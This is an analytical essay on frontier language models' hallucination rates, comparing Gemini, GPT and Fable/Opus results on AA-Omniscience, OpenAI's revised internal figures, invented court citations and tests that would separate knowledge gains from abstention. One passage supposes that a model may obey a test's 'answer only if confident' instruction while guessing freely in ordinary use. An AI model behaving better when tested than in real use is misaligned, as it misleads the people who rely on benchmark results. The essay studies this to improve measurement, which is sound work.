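The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell by one point, according to Artificial Analysis. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 right and 22 wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro had skipped questions at random until it answered equally few, it would have got about 45 right and 32 wrong. The new abstentions therefore fell mostly on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

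Of the two controls, Gemini 3 Pro with a threshold on its own confidence is harder to beat than random abstention. To match Argon's totals, the threshold would have had to withhold 31 of Gemini 3 Pro's 39 wrong answers and only 6 of its 56 right ones. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the confidence signal would have to rank a right answer above a wrong one about 93% of the time. Yona and colleagues found that signals in published work do so 70–85% of the time. Argon therefore probably did more than move along Gemini 3 Pro's risk-coverage curve. The totals are consistent with Argon judging the limits of its knowledge better than Gemini 3 Pro could, but also with Argon knowing more and withholding some answers it knows.

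Carbon then recovered much of the lost coverage. Compared with Argon on version 1.1, it abstained about 13 fewer times per hundred questions, giving 10 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones.

OpenAI's record is uneven. In April 2025, its system card for o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, and OpenAI suggested that it made more claims overall, both true and false. Later that year, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mostly by abstaining.

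Not all of its successors were as cautious. Mr Branding (2025), a blog that reposted Artificial Analysis' figures, lists a rate of 51% for GPT-5.1 at high effort. AIGazine puts GPT-5.4 at 89%, with an accuracy of about 50%. Different effort settings may explain some of the increase, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted nearly every question.

The improvement in GPT-6 Astra is more convincing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra answered about 15 fewer questions per hundred than GPT-5.6 Sol and still got more right, so it must have both known more and guessed less.

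On version 1.1, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This does not necessarily mean a return to guessing. If GPT-6 Astra got 62 questions right and 19 wrong on this version, and its successor got 68 right and 19 wrong, the rate would rise from 50% to 59% with no increase in errors.

The gains in Anthropic's Fable seem to come more from knowledge than from caution. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43 on the original version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis, so it got about 24% wrong. On version 1.1, Fable 5.2 got 79% right and 12% wrong, while abstentions and partly right answers together stayed at about 9%. Most models scored lower on the new version, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the increase. Fable was tested with a "fallback", apparently a second model that takes over some requests, so a few of the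 answers may not be Fable's own.

The company's Opus models have been less consistent. Mr Branding gives a rate of 58% for Opus 4.5 in late 2025. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives 36% for Opus 4.8 in June 2026. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in October on the newer version.

If a remedy is part of how a company trains its models, it should carry over to the next one. Google's hallucination rates have stayed low for two models so far, Argon and Carbon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates have not stabilized.

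### Possible causes

Companies seldom disclose enough about training for outsiders to trace a change in scores to its cause, but the scores are evidence against some explanations, including model size. The blog arrowtsx.dev argues that huge models trained on huge amounts of factual text learn to always give an answer. Some of its figures fit that explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2 has less than half as many weights and a rate of 28%. But the blog also estimates that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are in the same size range, and their rates were 86% and 36%. Differences in training or instructions are a more likely reason for that gap.

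Pressure from leaderboards may also have contributed. The Intelligence Index included AA-Omniscience by March 2026, and hallucination rates at Google and OpenAI later fell sharply. But the timing is not a close match. Google had already cut its rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 took first place on the index in April despite guessing on nearly every question it could not answer correctly, evidently because AA-Omniscience was only one of ten benchmarks.

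A third possibility is that newer models follow instructions better. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if confident. A model could get a low hallucination rate by obeying that instruction and still guess freely in ordinary conversations, where nobody gives it. Moon's results with small models show how large such an effect can be.

### What OpenAI says about its own models

OpenAI also measures hallucination with an internal test. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 66%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. By that evening, the rates had become 2% and 9.4%, a reduction of 79%. A day later, the page showed the original rates again.

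OpenAI told Forlini that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That explanation is reasonable, and Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common. But a few points is about as large as Astra's whole rate. The announcement also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and users may get a different setting.

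Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that Astra's system card gives almost no details of the test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% could be due to chance. If there were 500 questions, those rates would mean 10 and 21 errors, and a handful of changed verdicts could account for much of the difference. Chance could not explain a difference that large if there were 50,000 questions.

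Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol on both the internal test and AA-Omniscience. The second result is useful confirmation because Artificial Analysis is independent of OpenAI. The two rates, 4.2% and 51%, are not comparable because the tests use different questions and the internal test may use a different denominator.

Neither test covers faithfulness to a supplied document. Voss cites a summarisation leaderboard from the company Vectara, updated in July 2026, on which GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3.3%. A newer model with more knowledge is not necessarily better at sticking to a supplied text. *HalluHard* also found that leading models often misreport the sources they retrieve.

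### Invented citations in court

Public records of harm are another possible guide besides benchmarks. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

Hallucination by the leading models did not increase eightfold that year. The tracker's total appears to be cumulative, in which case it could only grow, and it depends on how many lawyers use AI, how many check its output, and how hard judges and opponents look for mistakes. If lawyers prepared ten times as many filings with AI in the second year as in the first, and the number of newly discovered cases rose sevenfold, the risk per filing would have fallen by 30%. Nobody has a reliable count of filings prepared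 with AI. Many of the lawyers may also have used cheaper or older models than those at the top of the leaderboards.

The count does show that hallucination still causes serious trouble in law, where the remedy is well known. Looking up each cited case in a legal database would expose any that don't exist, whichever model wrote the brief.

Developers may also begin to face legal liability for their models' errors. Voss reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI search summaries, because the court regarded them as Google's own. If other courts agree, companies will have a reason other than benchmark scores to prevent errors.

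### Measurements that would settle it

Testers could easily collect some of the missing evidence by asking each model to guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. If Argon's accuracy rose from 50% to well above Gemini 3 Pro's 56% on the same questions, Argon would be able to answer more questions correctly than its original score suggests, but would be abstaining on some of them. If its accuracy rose only to about 56%, the improvement would be in choosing when to answer. Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show how useful this comparison can be.

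Testers could also remove the instruction to answer only if confident, or ask the questions in the middle of a long conversation. Publishing both the hallucination rate and accuracy at every effort setting would show how much of a reported improvement comes from the setting.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor at equal coverage takes more work, because the tester needs a good confidence signal from the older model. Semantic entropy would provide one, but it requires about ten answers to each question. Companies often withdraw old models, so the tester would have to run the comparison while both were still available.

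Only the developer can directly test what caused an improvement. It would train two copies of the same pretrained model identically except for the supposed remedy, then publish how often each copy answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained on subjects that the remedy's training data did not cover. Academic researchers routinely run such comparisons with small open models. A company could run one with a smaller version of its own model and publish the results without revealing the details of the training method.
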